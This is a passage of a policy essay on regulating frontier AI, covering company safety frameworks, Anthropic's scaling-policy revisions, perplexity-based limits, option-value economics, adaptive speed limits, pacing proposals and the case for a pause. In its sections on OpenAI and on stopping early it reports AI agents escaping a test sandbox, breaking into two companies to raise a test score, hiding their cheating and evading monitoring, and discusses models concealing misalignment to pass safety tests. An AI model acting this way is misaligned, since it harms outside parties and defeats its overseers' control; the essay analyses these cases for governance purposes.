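Supporters of this approach also argue that companies know their systems best and can revise their rules faster than a legislature can. Companies govern themselves mainly through published safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve such frameworks, most of which follow a similar sequence.

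A company first works out how a model could cause severe harm, then sets a capability threshold. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" for biological weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It can reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Version 3.0 of its framework sets them for misuse, automated machine-learning research and misalignment.

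The company then tests whether a model is near a threshold. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, or the result will be falsely reassuring. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public history of its policy that some tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting the model make several attempts and counting the best.

A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, monitoring, and security against model theft. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development.

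If the safeguards aren't ready, the company halts. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Naver, Amazon and xAI had promised to hold back a dangerous model but not to stop building it.

The company usually judges each step. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks. Keeping these decisions in-house makes the rules easy to update. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed so often, and a law naming particular tests would have gone out of date just as quickly.

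But a company can use the same freedom to loosen its rules. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. It argued, perhaps correctly, that so few employees could steal a model that the change would not affect the risk much, and it did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

### What Anthropic promises about pausing alone

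In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 ended this unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It gives displacement as the reason, and says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

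The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

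Anthropic's commitment to pause does not cover a close race in which one rival is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell whether any rival is. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so, but it has not promised to. Self-governance most needs to work in a close race with a careless rival.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he gave it credit for admitting this openly. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who had pushed for the change, answered such criticism in advance. It argued that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on that post replied that Anthropic employees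 had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Both accounts can be true. Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months. A promise that its maker may withdraw is still worth something, but a government that relies on it should allow for the chance that it will not last.

### A shared limit and how to measure it

Altman and Brockman's proposal addresses the gap in Anthropic's policy by having the leading companies act together. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin reported that they suggested perplexity as a shared measure of capability, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

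Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point, the model assigns a probability, p, to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. If perplexity falls from 10 to 8, the loss falls from 2.30 to 2.08. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

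*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, though he acknowledged this would help competitors see where the company stood.

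Loss has advantages as a yardstick. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought using loss was much better than limiting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

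Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which poses its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

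Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared openly released models with the same perplexity and found that their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

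### How OpenAI behaved in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In September the company stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

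Supporters of self-governance can fairly point out that OpenAI made the incident public and halted its own work, to its own disadvantage. Misbehaviour led to shutdown and repair, as Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip example predicts. Other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument held up less well. They had expected agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings, but OpenAI's agents pursued a test score effectively enough to break into two companies. They had also assumed that organisations would decide when a system was ready for access to anything important, but these agents took access that nobody had given them. The agents did this during testing, when a framework that only restricts releases would have had no effect.

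The incident also weakens the claim that companies know their systems best, or at least well enough. In October, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that it had found gaps in how OpenAI was monitoring its internal agents in July, including several ways for an agent to avoid being monitored. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders test its monitoring, and it had said in September that it had strengthened that monitoring and the isolation of its systems. But the review is better evidence for outside inspection than for leaving companies to check themselves.

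### The prisoner's dilemma among laboratories

Even a company that knows its systems well may not act on what it knows if a rival is close behind. The numbers below, which are again invented, show how valuable each outcome is to two companies, A and B, with A's value first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B slows down and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* described the position of the staff who signed it in much the same way, citing "intense competitive pressure". The signatories, who included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported. Jacob Coxon, a researcher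 who left Anthropic in September, criticised Anthropic and OpenAI more bluntly, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

One reply from those who still prefer voluntary limits is to make promises conditional. If two companies each promise to slow down only if the other does, and each can see what the other is doing, neither risks being left behind. Anthropic's second commitment to delay works roughly this way. But it is hard for companies to see what their rivals are doing, although publishing loss curves helps a little. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

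Another reply is that the table has the wrong numbers. A company that wins a race to build an uncontrollable system suffers the catastrophe along with everyone else. If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, slowing down becomes the better choice for a company that expects its rival to slow down too. Companies that trust each other would then slow down without being forced. This works only if their leaders believe in the danger. A chief executive who is confident that alignment is easy will still value racing alone at 4, so voluntary agreements could fail because leaders disagree about how difficult alignment is.

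A third group doubts that the race is the main problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think that concentrating AI in a few companies is itself a danger, and that competition reduces it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would guard against control by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). People who hold this view have little reason to want the leading companies to agree on limits.

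Anthropic does not belong to that group and does not think its own framework is enough. Amodei has called for mandatory safety testing, and the company concludes in its policy that third-party oversight of every relevant frontier developer is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. Support for relying on company commitments alone is therefore narrower than the number of published frameworks suggests. Light rules could still strengthen those commitments. A law requiring companies to disclose incidents, training progress and the results of outside audits would not stop anyone from building a model, but it would let each company check whether its rivals were keeping their side of a conditional promise.

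## The case for tightening rules in stages

Many supporters of disclosure laws see them as the first stage of a longer plan. They would start with rules that impose little burden, learn from the disclosures, and move to stronger rules if the evidence of danger grows. This approach is appealing because of its option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### What waiting is worth

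Economists first developed the argument in work on natural resources. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can justify restricting it when the project cannot be undone and people expect to learn more about its consequences.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, reduce the argument to two periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a valley now brings a benefit of 1 unit in the first period. In the second period, the development has an 80% chance of being worth 10 units and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 20. Developing at once has an expected value of 1 + 8 − 4 = 5. Waiting and then developing with no new knowledge is worth only 4, so a planner who ignores the possibility of learning will develop at once. But if the planner waits and learns which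 case holds before the second period, they can develop in the good case and leave the valley alone in the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Economists call the 4 units that learning adds to the value of waiting the quasi-option value.

The planner should develop at once only if the first-period benefit is greater than the expected loss in the bad case, which is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The size of the good outcome doesn't matter, because a planner who waited would still collect it, even if it were 1,000 units instead of 10. For AI, the case against waiting therefore depends on what people lose during the wait, including the lives that an earlier treatment would have saved, rather than on how large the eventual benefits are.

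Under Arrow and Fisher's argument, some irreversible steps are still justified. If the first-period benefit in the example were 5 units, the planner should go ahead. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay is also pointless if nobody learns anything from it. Fisher and Hanemann add that the source of the knowledge matters. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field contains oil, which is a reason to allow some drilling, but a botanist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down. AI resembles both cases, because researchers can learn a lot from existing models, but some faults may appear only in more capable ones.

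### Two opposite assumptions about learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn how risky a technology is only through the passage of time. In their model, a new technology raises growth but may lead to a disaster, after which some of the industries using it cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose people initially put the chance that the technology is disastrous at 20%, and that a disaster, if there is one, takes two years on average to arrive. Their estimate falls to about 8% after two quiet years and 3% after four. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do least harm, and speed up only when a disaster has become unlikely.

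Acemoglu and Lensman find that, when the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology should eventually be adopted more slowly. This is because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay loses a smaller share of its long-run benefits. In their model, companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Industry-specific taxes could correct this. If a government can't set them, it can ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

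Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI. The more widely they use it, the likelier they are to find out. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 unit per period, that it also causes 4 units of damage if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Someone who expected to learn nothing would use AI only if the chance of harm was below 25%. With full use in the first period, however, people learn the truth and can stop if it is bad. That makes full use worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%. (The draft's general formula has a sign error, but its expected payoffs give this figure.)

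This result depends on being able to stop using AI. If the first step is irreversible, full use at once is best only when the chance of harm is below about 15%. At 25%, the best first step is to use AI at half scale, so that people can learn something while limiting the damage. Even Gans's model therefore supports a gradual approach when adoption is irreversible and the risk is substantial.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an Economic Policy summary of Gans's work, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning during it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this learning will happen, which is optimistic, because a year without incident from today's models is weak evidence about models that nobody has built. But Gans considers ordinary harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, which people survive and can study. If the harm is permanent loss of control,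 people who learn by doing could discover the danger too late to act on it.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it up increases the benefit or harm. Scaling up and the passage of time both reveal information about which it is. The two can interact, since a side effect of a large deployment may become visible only years later.

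The regulator in this model faces a company that knows at least as much as she does, and she can't tell how much more. The company is also biased towards scaling up, either because it escapes some of the harm or because it gets an outsized share of the gains.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level she would choose if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. The company pays nothing at or below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The regulator adjusts later caps as she learns more.

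Suppose that the technology is at level 10 and the regulator, who would take it to 20 this year, sets a cap there. If the company knows nothing more than the regulator and goes to 20, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company concludes from private tests that 50 is safe, the cap stops it at 20. If the tests instead reveal a fault and the company stays at 10, the regulator has no reason to object. The company leans towards scaling, so if it judges that waiting is better, society has even more reason to wait because it would suffer more of the harm.

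Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in Theorem 1 that no other system of taxes or limits has a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the company may learn and however strong its bias. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than the path she would choose herself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit never does worse than her path, because the company departs from it only by going slower, and only when going slower helps society on average.

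Theorem 2 shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. A scheme that rewarded the company for moving closer to the cap could offer the same guarantee at the start. But she would later do better by removing the reward, so that bad news could still persuade the company to stop. The speed limit works without the regulator having to promise what she will do later. This is valuable because governments change every few years, and Anthropic's unconditional promise to hold back lasted 29 months.

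*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why a hard limit can be safer than a tax. When a potential harm is rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic, a company grows steadily more optimistic as long as nothing goes wrong. It may always be just optimistic enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. A simple tax on development can therefore allow losses with no upper bound, while a hard limit stops the company however optimistic it is.

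### How far the theorems reach

The guarantee is only as good as the regulator's judgement. Under the theorem, a badly informed regulator can't do better in the worst case than follow her own bad plan. The regulator must also be able to see how far the company has scaled and to enforce the penalty. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them. Their model has one company and no foreign rivals, so it doesn't address displacement.

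Whether scaling AI is irreversible depends on what a developer has done with the model. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. A company can do that with a model on its own computers, but it can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download or make its competitors forget a training method. The assumption that scaling is irreversible therefore fits knowledge and open models better than it fits a single closed system.

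The model also leaves out a major reason for going slowly, which is to give researchers time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to include this by letting a bad technology become good at a rate that falls as the technology's scale increases. Both theorems still hold, and waiting becomes more valuable.

Although their results support speed limits in principle, Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in a version dated 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The attack makes their remark about harm less reassuring, though the damage was too limited to refute it.

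### From disclosure to testing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended a staged approach in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He argues that disclosure was the right demand from 2023 to 2025, because people could see that AI might become dangerous but not how, and detailed rules would probably have missed the main risks. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary policy. When a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out.

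Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that such laws are no longer enough. He cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He now wants regulation similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft in the United States. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed or reverse its release. The law would limit this power to the four dangers and include protections against political favouritism.

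Amodei thinks a third stage may be necessary, perhaps soon. He thinks governments may need more aggressive measures if the most powerful systems come to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. He doesn't say what those measures would be or what evidence would show they were needed. He prefers to design policy for the dangers emerging now while preparing to respond faster to the next ones.

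Amodei's history supports the first step better than the second. Starting with disclosure allowed later rules to be more precise, and testing for cyberattacks makes more sense now that models can carry them out. But he also worries that governments' first moves are at least a year behind the technology, and Congress can take several years to act. If the third stage begins with a new debate about what to do, it could arrive even later.

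### Conditions written in advance

One way to shorten that debate is to hold it early. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, promoted if-then commitments for this purpose in 2024. In such a commitment, a developer or government names a dangerous ability and the protection that must accompany it. If a model gains the ability before the protection is ready, the developer must delay. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, then before releasing the model, the developer would have to show that outsiders couldn't get that help from it.

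People who disagree about whether or when AI will gain a dangerous capability can accept the same commitment to stricter rules if it does. Someone who thinks the capability will never appear expects never to have to act on the commitment, while someone who thinks it will appear next year gets the protection they want. The capability thresholds in company safety frameworks work this way. A law could use the same structure and stop companies from rewriting the condition.

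It can be hard to decide whether the "if" has happened. Nolan reports that several outside safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which would have obliged the company to halt development. By 29 July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the attack had crossed it. The company did pause training after the attack, so the dispute may not have changed what it did that month. But it made that decision itself, and nobody outside the company could have settled whether the commitment applied.

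### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several leading AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signatories feared this could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results.

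The signatories asked the government for what the economists call an option, in this case the ability to slow down later, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a first-day count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. They made up about 4% of the three companies' employees, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, so we can't infer from the letter what most employees think. It is better evidence of what the leadership thinks, because the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and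 Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed.

The letter attracted this support partly by being vague. Nate Soares, who expects alignment to be very hard, called it "softpedaling". He objected that phrases like "emerging risks" let the public think of models that escape from test environments, while some signatories have human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or how soon it would come. Such ambiguity is a reasonable way to win support for preparation, but it doesn't help a government decide when to use what it has prepared.

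In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the leading companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to keep working together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capability.

### Measures worth taking even if the danger is small

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter's request in August. It found good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much weaker evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. IFP concluded that the government should prepare now, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

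IFP gives five criteria for early measures. They should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and they should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They should impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear. They should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, or create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

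One of IFP's 23 recommendations is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for the body. Another recommendation is to fund contests to develop technology for verifying how data centres use their chips. In the most ambitious contest, teams would sign mock agreements about how to use small computing clusters, then compete for prizes by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated. A third is to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new pathogens, which would genetically sequence samples from travellers, wastewater and hospitals.

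The pathogen system easily meets the third criterion, because it would be useful in a natural pandemic. The verification contests are a purer example of spending now to keep an option open. IFP warns that without verification technology, an international agreement to pace AI might require intrusive inspections or the shutdown of whole data centres, so pacing could in practice mean pausing. IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on verification. Other items on the list are harder to call low-regret. Tighter controls on chip exports, for instance, take sales away from chipmakers whether or not automated research turns out to be dangerous.

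IFP also defines pacing in the form of an if-then commitment. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research, which it could use instead to spread existing AI more widely or make further automation safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP doesn't think the present level of automation justifies such a step, and it leaves the hardest part, choosing the thresholds, to future guidelines.

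### Four ways to pace AI within one country

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, makes more specific proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options that the US government could impose on companies. It recommends starting with the simplest and moving to the more demanding ones as the government's skills improve, but using only one of the middle two.

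| Option | What companies would have to do | What an auditor would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | Whether the computing power really serves outside customers |
| Compute shares | Use at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for open safety research | Where the computing power goes, what data the company trains on, and whether it publishes its safety work |
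| Older models only | Use AI in AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier | What models are doing inside the company, in enough detail to recognise AI research |
| Risk cap | Keep the estimated risk of an existential catastrophe below a limit, such as 1% a month | Almost everything that an employee can see, including future plans |

The halt is a stopgap. Auditors can check compliance fairly easily because any use of computing power other than serving customers would break the rule. Companies could still stockpile data for later training and keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

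The compute shares would leave only 5% of a company's computing power for making models more capable. Auditors would have to make sure that the company didn't get around this limit by training on its customers' conversations or by paying an outside firm to generate training data. They would also have to deal with the frequent overlap between safety research and capability research. To address this, the AI Futures Project would make the company publish the code and results of its safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety share for capability research would then pay for all the computing and give its discoveries to its rivals. However, researchers may avoid testing their best ideas on the company's real systems if publication would expose its secrets. The proposal therefore starts the safety share at around 5% and raises it once the rules work.

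The nine-month rule restricts which models can help build new ones. A nine-month lag would slow progress a great deal if AI soon starts to accelerate research dramatically, but would hardly matter if AI adds little. People who doubt that this acceleration is coming therefore have less reason to oppose the rule. The rule also delays when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. But an auditor would have to judge whether each use of a model counted as AI research, which is harder than measuring how much computing power a company uses.

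The AI Futures Project thinks the risk cap would be best if the government could run it well. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company's plans over a coming period, and the government would average their estimates. Unlike a limit on computing power, the cap would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving. It would also let companies move faster when they could show that this was safe.

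The suggested limit is very high compared with other industries. If each of three companies posed a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. The AI Futures Project offers the number only as an illustration, based on a guess that the risk would be 75% with no restraint. The project also points out that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. A risk of 1% a month is roughly 14,000 times as high per hour, and the accident would be far worse. Amodei's comparison with aviation describes the kind of institution he wants, but nobody yet knows how to hold AI developers to anything like aviation's level of safety.

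### Triggers that come late or never

All these plans could fail if the condition for tightening the rules is met too late, or if interested parties argue that it hasn't been met. The AI Futures Project is confident that strong pacing should begin around when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. But it warns against simply waiting for that milestone, because the government might change its mind, or models might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that they have reached this one. It also expects companies to press the risk assessors to declare their models safe.

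Using conditions that are harder to dispute would help. An auditor can count chips and check when a model finished training. A company would also be more likely to be caught bribing an official to ignore a violation than influencing an expert's estimate. But a model's age and share of computing power are only loosely related to danger, and the conditions that track danger most closely, such as an assessor's estimate of risk, are the easiest to dispute.

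A government can also change what happens by default. Under an if-then commitment, development continues until someone establishes that a threshold has been crossed, so delay favours the developer. Under a speed limit, the cap applies from the start, and a law could keep it in place until the regulator had enough evidence to raise it, so delay would favour caution. The drawback is that the cap restricts development even if alignment is easy.

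The AI Futures Project's main reply is to practise now. Its members disagree about whether strong pacing would be good today, but all support starting a moderate version immediately. Companies would set aside 5% to 20% of their computing power for open safety work, and the government would choose auditors and negotiate their access before it needed them. Officials would gain experience, and strengthening an existing restriction would be easier than passing a new one.

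The decision table shows how much this could achieve. In the earlier example, a late pause had a 45% chance of starting in time, slightly too low to justify waiting for a trigger. If practice raised the chance that officials recognise the evidence from 80% to 90%, and the chance that the government acts on it from 70% to 90%, the chance of a pause starting in time would rise to 65%. Waiting for the trigger would then be better than pausing at once, even with a false-alarm rate of 20%. But practice does much less to make clear evidence appear. If clear warning appears in a hard world only half the time, instead of 80% of the time, the chance of a pause starting in time falls to about 41%, and even a well-rehearsed government would do better to pause at once.

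## The case for stopping early

Rules that tighten in stages work only if a warning arrives in time. Some researchers doubt that one will, so they want governments to halt the most advanced AI development before anyone has proof of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, make the starkest version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, everyone will die. Most other supporters of a halt are less certain of this, and the case for a halt doesn't depend on being certain.

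### From irreversible failure to the burden of proof

The first premise is that people couldn't undo a loss of control. In a passage quoted in Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Yudkowsky says that nearly all the danger comes from having to get things right "on the first sufficiently-critical try". Soares compares the task to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch.

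Current methods also give no assurance about systems more capable than people. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, and that they tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. On Martin's scale, this looks more like level 4 than level 2. The agents may have wanted only a better test score, and Hugging Face did detect the intrusion and tell OpenAI. But if OpenAI's training and monitoring could not keep these agents within their instructions, there is little reason to trust the same methods with agents that are better at hiding what they do.

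The third premise is that there may be no warning before the dangerous step. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a former OpenAI researcher, explains why in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A misaligned system that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until it no longer has to, so a record of good behavior would be little evidence that it is safe.

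Passing safety tests can be weak evidence against the hard world. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives the hard world a 20% chance, then sees a new model pass every safety test. A model in the easy or intermediate world would certainly pass. If a model in the hard world would hide its faults well enough to pass 90% of the time, the chance of the hard world falls only to 0.18/0.98, or about 18%. If it would pass half the time, the chance falls to about 11%. In the earlier decision table, a pause beats regulation when the hard world has a chance above about 13%, so the good results should change the decision only if the tests often catch a model that is hiding its faults.

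The three premises together come close to describing the hard world. Someone who gives each premise a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives all three a 22% chance, which is high enough to favour a pause in the table. At 50% each, the chance of all three is 12.5%, and regulation is narrowly better. Moderate disagreement about each premise can therefore lead people to choose different policies.

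Supporters of a halt conclude that developers should have to show that superintelligence is safe before they build it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, puts the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, because governments don't pause most new technologies. That default has worked well for technologies whose failures people survive and learn from, so the dispute over the burden of proof is largely about the three premises. Under the statement's standard, the prohibition could continue even if alignment turned out to be easy, because scientists might never agree that it was.

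### Precaution as a legal duty

Some lawyers think states already have a duty to act. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, is a general principle of international law. It holds that when an activity threatens serious and possibly irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying preventive measures. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which can require a state to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. On this reading, a state that does nothing about the risk of extinction from AI is breaking an existing obligation, even though experts disagree about how large the risk is.

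Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires. Even if courts accepted their argument, it would establish only a duty to regulate AI, which a government could claim to meet with a licensing law.

Precaution is also harder to apply when action and inaction both carry grave risks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. But he thought that without AI there was at least a 50% chance of human extinction or severe social decline in the next century, most likely through engineered pandemics. If that risk were constant over the century, a ten-year delay would carry a risk of about 7%. To offset this, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI from 20% to about 14%. That may be achievable, and Alexander expected the other dangers to take generations to reach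 a crisis, so a short delay would be less risky than the 7% estimate implies. A century's delay would be much harder to defend on his numbers.

### Three policies called a pause

Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that would halt advanced AI development until new rules exist. The AI Futures Project recommends a slow international path, which it calls Plan A. Supporters of all three want to avoid a race to superintelligence, but the policies would stop different things and end under different conditions.

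| Policy | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite ban | Training of more capable general AI, and research that makes it easier | Confidence that development no longer risks extinction, with no date set |
| Halt until rules exist | Advanced AI development, while superintelligence stays banned for good | A working federal agency with safety rules and a review process |
| Slow international path | Runaway automated research, and later any progress beyond top human experts | Alignment reliable enough for both the United States and China to proceed |

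Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a very low limit on unmonitored hardware, such as eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, because nobody knows how little computing power a dangerous system would need. They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods.

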